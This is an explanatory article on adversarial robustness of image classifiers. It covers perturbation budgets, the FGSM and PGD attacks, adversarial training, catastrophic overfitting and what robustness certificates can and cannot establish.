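# Robustness certificates for image classifiers: what attack tests measure and what can be certified

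## Small changes that fool classifiers, and three meanings of "certificate"

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ostrich". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. The best make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but someone who can compute how a network responds to each pixel can make it return a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Researchers measure it either by attacking the classifier and counting the images it still labels correctly, or by proving mathematically that no small change can alter its answer for a given image. A robustness certificate, in the usual technical sense, is the result of such a proof, though statisticians and certification bodies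 use the word "certificate" for other things.

### Scores, loss and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The values usually run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The network computes a score for each class from this list. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of robustness proofs, writes the scores for an image x as f(x) and the predicted label, the class with the highest score, as F(x).

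The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a dog gets 7.1 for "dog", 5.6 for "wolf" and less for every other class, its margin is 1.5. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive, so an attacker only has to push the margin below zero.

A loss is a number that grows as the scores fit the correct label worse. The most common loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores to probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. During training, a computer calculates how the loss would change with a small shift in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use the same calculus to find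 how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose a little. These rates, one for every pixel value, make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They show which pixel values affect the loss most when changed slightly, and computing them takes about as much computation as one training step on that picture.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Spammers had reasons to fool classifiers long before image recognition worked well. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks to 1988 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and credits two 2004 papers with showing that altered messages could get past simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a much more general method that uses the classifier's gradient to choose how to change the input.

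Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated the attack as an optimization problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online copy of a 2013 paper. The attacker lowers the classifier's score for "malicious" as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They first tried this on handwritten digits, with a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) trained to tell 3 from 7. A few hundred small gradient steps turned a 3 into an image that the classifier labelled 7, although it hardly looked like a 7. Then they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. These detectors count keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. Adding five to ten keywords got almost any malicious file past the simplest detector. An attacker who had never seen the trained detector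 did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files.

In that paper, the neural networks at first seemed far more robust than the other detectors because their scores barely changed over large regions of the input space. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search for attacks stopped almost at once. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the search continued and many more attacks succeeded, which showed that the networks were vulnerable.

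Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had started the boom in deep learning for images the year before. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces one of the results, a photograph of a dog that AlexNet labels an ostrich after a change too faint to see. Szegedy and colleagues picked their pictures at random, and AlexNet labelled all the altered versions ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too,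 including ones with a different design or different training data.

Random noise is much less effective at fooling classifiers than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still recognised 51% of images under random noise heavy enough to make them hard to read, but none of the adversarial images, which looked almost unchanged. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and a single step of brightness per value (ε = 1/255), the score rises by about 5.9. If the directions are random, the contributions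 mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen. NIST mentions another possible explanation, which is that networks rely on features of images that people do not perceive.

### Budgets and the attacker

Any classifier will fail if the attacker may replace the dog with an ostrich, so a claim about robustness needs a limit on the change. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that δ may have, and the size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it:

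- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why attack budgets are often written as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a small colour image at once, each by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0.

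An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in one value or spread over many. With ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, the attacker may shift one value by 36 steps or 1,296 values by one step each, because 36² = 1,296. Those 1,296 values are less than 1% of the values in a 224 by 224 colour image. The same number sets very different limits under the two norms, so a robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm. Neither norm is a good measure of what people notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nothing that matters to a viewer, yet it can exceed both budgets many times over.

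The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST explains that the assumption is made to test a system against the worst case. Attack tests are weaker when the tester lacks gradients. The assumption doesn't affect the quantity these tests are meant to measure, because whether a harmful change exists within the budget doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

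### What attacks and proofs can each establish

That quantity is the true robust accuracy. For an image x with correct label y, drawn at random from the population of interest, it is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label under every change within the budget:

RA(ε) = P[ F(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The budget allows for no change at all, so an image that the classifier gets wrong from the start counts as a failure. With ε = 0, the formula gives clean accuracy, the ordinary test score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks designed for easy proofs, defines the same quantity as the probability that the prediction is correct and stays the same under every change within the budget.

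Nobody can compute it by checking every allowed image. At ε = 8/255, each pixel value has up to 17 possible settings, so a picture with 3,072 such values has up to roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants. Faster exact methods exist, but Li and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete, which in practice makes exact answers infeasible for networks of ordinary size.

An attack is a search for one harmful δ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many, but success and failure mean the same thing for any attack. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered image. If the attack fails, either no harmful change exists or the search was too weak, as it was against the neural networks in the PDF experiment. Accuracy under attack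 is the share of images still classified correctly after the attack. It includes every truly robust image and possibly some vulnerable ones, so it is an upper bound on the share of images that are truly robust.

A proof errs in the other direction. A typical method computes a floor below which the margin cannot fall anywhere within the budget. If the floor is above zero, the label is safe. If not, Li and colleagues note, the image may be vulnerable or the floor may simply be too pessimistic. A method is sound if it never passes an image that some change within the budget could flip. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that a sound method has proved stable, leaves out every vulnerable image and possibly some robust ones. Put together:

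**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack**

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 images. It proves that 40 of them keep the correct label under every allowed change. It finds errors on another 35, including images that the classifier got wrong before any attack. For the remaining 25, it finds neither a proof nor a successful attack.

| Result for the image | Images | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
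|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and proved stable | 40 | counts | counts | counts |
| Undecided | 25 | does not count | unknown | counts |
| Broken | 35 | does not count | does not count | does not count |
| Total | 100 | 40% | 40% to 65% | 65% |

A laboratory that publishes only the 65% has reported the highest figure consistent with its evidence. If it runs a stronger attack that fools the classifier on 10 of the undecided images, the range shrinks from 40–65% to 40–55%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A tighter proof could similarly raise the lower end.

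The inequality holds only when all three figures concern the same classifier, images, norm and budget. For example, a certified accuracy for an ℓ2 budget of 0.14 cannot be combined with an attack result for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The software must also be correct, because a bug in the proof code can make the lower figure too high, and an attack that exceeds the budget can make the upper one too low. The range of 40–65% describes only those 100 images. If they are treated as a sample from a larger population, the 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%.

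### Three things people call a certificate

In most of the technical literature, a certificate applies to one image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines it as a yes-or-no decision, where a "yes" for image x at radius r implies that the classifier gives every image within distance r of x the same label as x. Some methods establish this with certainty, others with a stated confidence such as 99.9%.

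That definition does not mention the correct label. If the classifier mistakes a dog for an ostrich, a valid certificate can guarantee that it makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. All of its predictions can be certified, but it is useless. Milder cases occur in practice. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 for 70.06% of the images, but certified accuracy was only 56.08%, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong label.

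In a laboratory, researchers know the correct labels and exclude wrong answers from the count. A deployed classifier has no such labels, and an attacker may already have altered the picture it receives. Cullen and colleagues stress that an adversarial example can itself be certified, so a certificate doesn't show that a picture is clean. The standard reply, which they accept, is that if the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the classifier must give the received picture the same label as the original. But this depends on the attacker staying within the budget, which no computation on the picture can check, and even then the classifier may have mislabelled the original.

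Statistical certificates instead cover a population of images. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a model's adversarial risk, which is the probability that the model classifies a random image correctly but misclassifies it after a named attack with the most damaging settings. A model is (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that has at most probability ζ of passing a model whose risk exceeds α. With α = 10% and ζ = 5%, a model whose risk exceeds 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image. PROSAC's certificate also covers only the named attack, so a better attack could produce a higher risk on the same model.

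Outside research, a certificate is a document that an organisation issues. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional procedure. A certification authority specifies a property, a target and a way of collecting evidence. An accredited laboratory then collects the evidence, and the authority awards the certificate if the evidence supports the property. The evidence need not include a proof. In the paper's example, the target is a malware detector, and one requirement is that it catch more than 95% of malicious samples that the laboratory has altered to evade it. The detector caught none of them. If it had caught 96%, the authority could have certified it as robust on that evidence, even though the test doesn't guarantee the result for any individual file.

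## The one-step test: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack in common use. It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, in the paper that explained adversarial examples as the sum of many small changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, this single step finds the worst change that the budget allows. For a neural network, it often finds a harmful change but can miss nearly all such changes, especially on networks trained on FGSM images.

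### Deriving the step

Write L(x) for the loss on image x with its correct label, and g for the gradient at x, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with pixel value i. For a small change δ, calculus gives the first-order approximation

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker has to make this sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The terms don't interact, so each can be maximised separately: δᵢ should be +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The attacked image is therefore

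**x + ε · sign(g)**

and the approximate loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The software then clips any value that has gone below 0 or above 1.

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient component. If three pixel values have gradients of 0.3, −0.02 and 1.1, then at ε = 8/255 they move by +8, −8 and +8 brightness levels, although changing the second barely affects the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, moving the second value doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under an ℓ2 budget it would, and the same calculation gives a step proportional to the gradient g.

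### Where one step is enough

For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin on an image is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where wᵢ is the correct class's weight for pixel value i minus the other class's weight. No change within the budget can lower this margin by more than ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). FGSM lowers it by exactly that amount, unless clipping limits the change, in which case FGSM still lowers the margin as much as any attack can. If FGSM fails on an image, this proves that no change within the budget can cause a misclassification.

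For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. This can reduce a margin of 0.5 to −0.46, which gives the image the wrong label. An image with a margin of 1.5 keeps a margin of at least 0.54 under any attack of this size, and its label cannot change until ε reaches about 12.5/255.

With more than two classes, the guarantee disappears even for linear models, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss mixes the weights of all the rival classes. A tester can restore it by taking a separate step against each rival. No such repair exists for neural networks. FGSM is sure to find the worst change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, but in a network it usually isn't, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. *Computing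 Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. The original image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the networks were more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is evidence against the strict form of the 2014 explanation. The attack can still work, because the gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction.

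### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their experiments included maxout networks, a strong design at the time.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear, two classes) | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% |
| Softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
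| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM images | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% |

The logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the digits before the attack. Because FGSM is exact for such a model, the model's 1% accuracy under attack is also its true robust accuracy on those images. The networks' accuracy under FGSM may be higher than their true robust accuracy.

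The budgets were large by current standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, which the researchers justified by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images before the attack, so the budget of 0.1 isn't a fraction of the usual brightness range and can't be compared directly with a modern budget of 8/255.

The last row is an early case of adversarial training, or training on attacked images. Half of the loss came from clean digits and half from FGSM versions, which the researchers recomputed as the weights changed. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates under FGSM of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. But the 17.9% error rate comes from testing with the same attack used in training, and later experiments showed that such tests can be misleading.

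### One point per image

An FGSM score is the share of images that the classifier still gets right when each image is moved to one corner of its allowed region. At a corner, every pixel value has moved by the full ε (before clipping), and the gradient at the original image determines which corner is used. The allowed region for an image with 3,072 values has about 10⁹²⁵ corners, and FGSM tests one of them and no other point in the region.

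One sign that FGSM-style tests can overstate robustness is that the accuracy they measure sometimes rises with the budget. True robust accuracy can't rise, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an attack on Inception v3, a large network for ImageNet photographs, using a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest score. Accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8/255 and 29.5% at ε = 16/255. The second figure is too high, since true robust accuracy at 16/255 can be at most 27.2%.

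### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues then trained Inception v3 on batches in which half the images had been attacked. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked at ε = 8/255. Since true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the 88.7% figure was at least 12 points too high.

FGSM computes the loss from the correct label, so the pattern of pluses and minuses that it adds depends on that label. Kurakin and colleagues believed that the pattern is simple enough for a network to learn to recognise, which would reveal the label. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when they trained and tested with the variant that steps towards the lowest-scoring class, which doesn't use the correct label. The network then scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. They also tested the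 2014 digit network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to stand out among the errors. They advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM computed from the true label, and recommended using the network's own prediction instead.

That advice doesn't go far enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes the same effect in attacks that never used the true label, and argues that it can happen in any network trained on one-step examples, because a step along the gradient may lower the loss. Kurakin and colleagues' own results show a bigger problem. Training with the variant that avoids the true label gave 74.5% accuracy against that variant at ε = 8/255. Against an attack that took ten small steps, a network trained the same way scored 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with ordinary training. Adversarial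 training gave almost no protection against the ten-step attack, even though accuracy on the one-step test was close to clean accuracy.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) offers a general explanation. A network can reach a low loss on one-step examples either by classifying the whole neighbourhood of each image correctly or by making its loss curve so sharply that the gradient at the original image no longer leads to an error. Training favours neither. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients hide errors that still exist nearby.

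### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD, the many-step attack, recomputes the gradient before each step. Training on PGD images works much better than early FGSM training did, but with N steps it takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM to save that time. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying the attack's starting point and step size. Then they tested every network with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

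| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point within the budget, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

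The full FGSM runs took about 12 minutes each and the PGD run took 69, so FGSM with a random start recovered most of PGD's robustness in under a fifth of the time. The two zeros are the important result for testing. Those networks were fairly robust partway through training, then lost all of that robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training images) while still getting better at resisting FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

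Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the collapse in a similar network. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone testing only with FGSM would have concluded that the network had become about twice as robust. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random nearby point. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the approximation behind FGSM no longer held. In a tiny network with four filters, they traced the damage to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find a single filter responsible in deep networks.

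A collapsed network can resist FGSM at one step size and fail at a smaller one. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM at several step sizes on a collapsed network that had trained at a fixed one. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Since 2/255 is well within a budget of 8/255, a shorter FGSM step would have exposed the failure in this case. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained at one ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew ε at random for each training image.

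Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular pattern sets off. They argue that the FGSM change carries a pattern specific to the correct class and that the network learns to respond to it, which is close to label leaking. With a budget of 16/255, one of their collapsed networks scored 80.80% on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. Unlike Kurakin and colleagues' network, it did slightly worse on FGSM images than on clean ones, so its FGSM score looks plausible.

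### Preventing the collapse

Random starts seem to help FGSM training mainly by making the average change smaller, since the linear approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. Wong and colleagues thought they helped by adding variety to the training attacks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found otherwise. When they restricted PGD training to the corners of the allowed region, which removes most of the variety, accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, against 50.48% for the normal version. They then trained with plain FGSM, using a shorter step of 7/255 and no randomness, and got 45.35%, against 45.60% with random starts. Even with random starts, training collapsed to 0% accuracy at ε = 10/255. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when gradients at nearby points point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than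 plain FGSM training.

More recent methods try to catch the problem early and with little extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to build the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, both of which training already computes. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD scores did. Their method uses this kind of information to adjust the attack's step size.

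Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Over one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training loss hardly changed between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, so minimizing it did not push the weights back. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan's fix is to test the network with PGD after every epoch and reset it to the average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. When this was combined with a modified training loss, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with two of four without it. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the collapse rate under the fix could still be as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the average drifts too.

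One-step training can produce real robustness when it doesn't collapse. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with FGSM or PGD and checked them with an exact solver, which verified 96.8% of images for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training at ε = 0.1. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10 under identical conditions. The best one-step method kept 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of stronger attacks, and took less than half as long as the best PGD training, which kept 50.49%. But reliability varied a lot, and one method averaged 32% with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. It took stronger attacks or proofs to establish these results, including which runs had collapsed.

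### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM takes about one forward and one backward pass per image, so it makes sense to run it first. An accuracy of 20% under FGSM at ε = 8/255 refutes a claim of 50% robust accuracy on the same images at that ε, but even with an accuracy of 80%, the classifier's robust accuracy could still be zero. Accuracy under attack that exceeds clean accuracy, or rises with ε, is a sign that the attack is failing and that the tester needs a better one.

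FGSM images can also fool a model whose gradients the attacker can't compute. Kurakin and colleagues found that 56% of the FGSM images that fooled one Inception v3 network at ε = 16/255 also fooled a second network trained separately. For the many-step version of the attack towards the lowest-scoring class, the figure was 13%.

FGSM is still used in scored audits. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) had AI agents audit models that make predictions from patient data, using a security score with FGSM robustness as one of its four components. Some of those models had been trained on FGSM examples, so that component tested them with the same attack used in their training. The score also includes a separate attack that searches for the decision boundary without gradients, which may catch weaknesses that FGSM misses.

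## The many-step test: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks an image in many small steps. It recomputes the gradient before each step and, if a step exceeds the perturbation budget, moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. Because the direction can change between steps, PGD finds many errors that FGSM misses. After 2017 it became the usual test of robustness and the usual source of attacked images for adversarial training. Like any attack, it can overstate robustness. On five small networks whose exact robustness researchers computed, the PGD score was between 0.3 and 9.8 points too high.

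### The update and its settings

Write x for the original image, xₜ for the attacked image after t steps and gₜ for the gradient of the loss at xₜ. With an ℓ∞ budget, the next image is

**xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) )**

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection treats each pixel value separately. With a budget of 8/255, a value that started at 120/255 can't go above 128/255, so if a step takes it to 129/255, the projection puts it back at 128/255. The software also keeps every value between 0 and 1. A single step of size ε from the original image is FGSM.

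With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α:

**xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₂ )**

The projection then shrinks the whole change if it is longer than ε. Suppose ε = 0.5 and a step has changed one pixel value by 0.48 and another by 0.36. This change has length 0.6, so the projection multiplies both numbers by 0.5/0.6, which gives 0.40 and 0.30. The direction of the change stays the same, whereas ℓ∞ clipping can alter it.

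A run usually begins at a random point within the budget because the gradient at the original image may be misleading, as it is after catastrophic overfitting. Different starting points can also lead to different errors, so testers often restart the attack several times. They count an image as broken if any run succeeds, so restarts can only lower the score. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness.

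The step size times the number of steps must be at least 2ε for a run to be able to reach every allowed point from every start, because two allowed settings of the same pixel value can be 2ε apart. More steps take more computation. An attack with 100 steps and 20 starts needs about 2,000 gradient computations per image, while FGSM needs one.

The tester also chooses which loss the attack should increase. This is usually cross-entropy, but some errors are easier to find with a loss based on the margin.

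### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image is a single number x that starts at 0, and an attacker can move it anywhere between −1 and 1, so ε = 1. Let the margin be m(x) = 1 − 4x + 3.2x². Its slope is −4 + 6.4x, and the attacker moves x in whichever direction lowers the margin.

| x | Margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −2.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
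| 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

At x = 0 the slope is negative, so FGSM moves the full distance to x = 1. The margin there is 0.2, so the label is still correct and the attack fails. The classifier is wrong for every x between about 0.35 and 0.90, a range that FGSM skips. PGD with a step of 0.25 moves first to x = 0.25, where the margin is also 0.2, and then to x = 0.5, where the margin is −0.2 and the label is wrong.

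PGD can still fail on this curve if its settings are bad. With a step of 1, it alternates between x = 0 and x = 1 however long it runs. With a step of 0.25 and an unlucky start at x = −1, it reaches only x = 0 after four steps and needs two more to find the error.

Even the successful run never reaches the lowest margin, which is −0.25 at x = 0.625, because it alternates between x = 0.5 and x = 0.75. It still finds an error, but an attack can miss a narrower range of errors by stepping back and forth across it. Auto-PGD, a later version of the attack, adapts its step size and adds momentum, partly to avoid such cycles. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse.

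### Training against PGD

Attackers had used repeated gradient steps since at least 2013. PGD became the standard after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula. They wanted the weights θ that solve

**min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the loss L on image x with label y. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of training images with PGD, then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this method when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still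 fell steadily in the experiments.

An exact solution to the inner problem could prove that the classifier is robust on a given image. If the highest cross-entropy loss within the budget is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the allowed region, so no attack within the budget can change the label. But PGD returns only the highest loss it has found, which may be lower than the true maximum, so a small training loss under PGD doesn't guarantee robustness.

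In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, larger networks reached a lower loss under attack. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same label to every image, although they could learn the task from clean images. The main results came from a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a widened residual network for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
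| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

With ordinary training, the same digit network fell to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM alone, so the improvement was large. The CIFAR-10 figure is now mainly of historical interest because the best networks of 2023 kept about 71% accuracy at the same budget under AutoAttack, a much stronger test.

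The digit column also illustrates the rule about step sizes. Forty steps of 0.01 add up to 0.4, but the allowed range for a pixel value can be 0.6 wide. Some runs therefore couldn't have reached the far side of the region, which may partly explain why 100 steps found more errors.

### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, which would make robustness to PGD a sign of robustness to every such attack. As evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and recorded the loss at the end of every run. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the region, yet their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

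The restarts are good evidence about what PGD usually finds. If 100,000 independent random starts produce no error, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead PGD to one. That doesn't rule out an error, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a region can contain many errors even though almost no runs reach it. Similar losses across runs don't rule one out either, because near the decision boundary a slightly higher loss can mean a different label. In Mądry and colleagues' own test, extra steps and restarts lowered accuracy on digits by nearly four points.

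Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, found direct counterexamples. Their interval attack computes bounds on the network's output over a small box around the current image and uses the slope of those bounds to move towards areas that may contain errors. Ordinary PGD then continues the search. They picked two digits on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded, and repeated the experiment with 100,000 random starts. PGD found no errors on either digit, while the interval attack found more than 50,000. The interval attack may not count as relying only on gradients, since it uses bounds over a region, but its last stage was PGD. PGD could therefore have reached those errors from a better starting point than any of the 100,000 random ones.

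Two hand-picked digits don't show how often this happens. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 test digits to attack a network that Mądry's group had trained and released. The interval attack had a success rate of 11.6%, compared with 7.2% for PGD. Much of that gap may come from using a fairly weak version of PGD. On a similar network, Mądry and colleagues had raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7% by going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) provides separate evidence from an attack that doesn't use gradient descent. Accuracy under that attack was similar to accuracy under PGD or significantly lower.

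The cleanest check of PGD compares its results with exact ones. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran an exact solver on networks small enough that, for every test image, it either found a perturbation within the budget that caused an error or proved that none existed. Four of these networks classified digits and had the same design, but were trained with different budgets. Training minimised a provable bound on the loss, and the researchers tested each network at the budget used to train it.

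| ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

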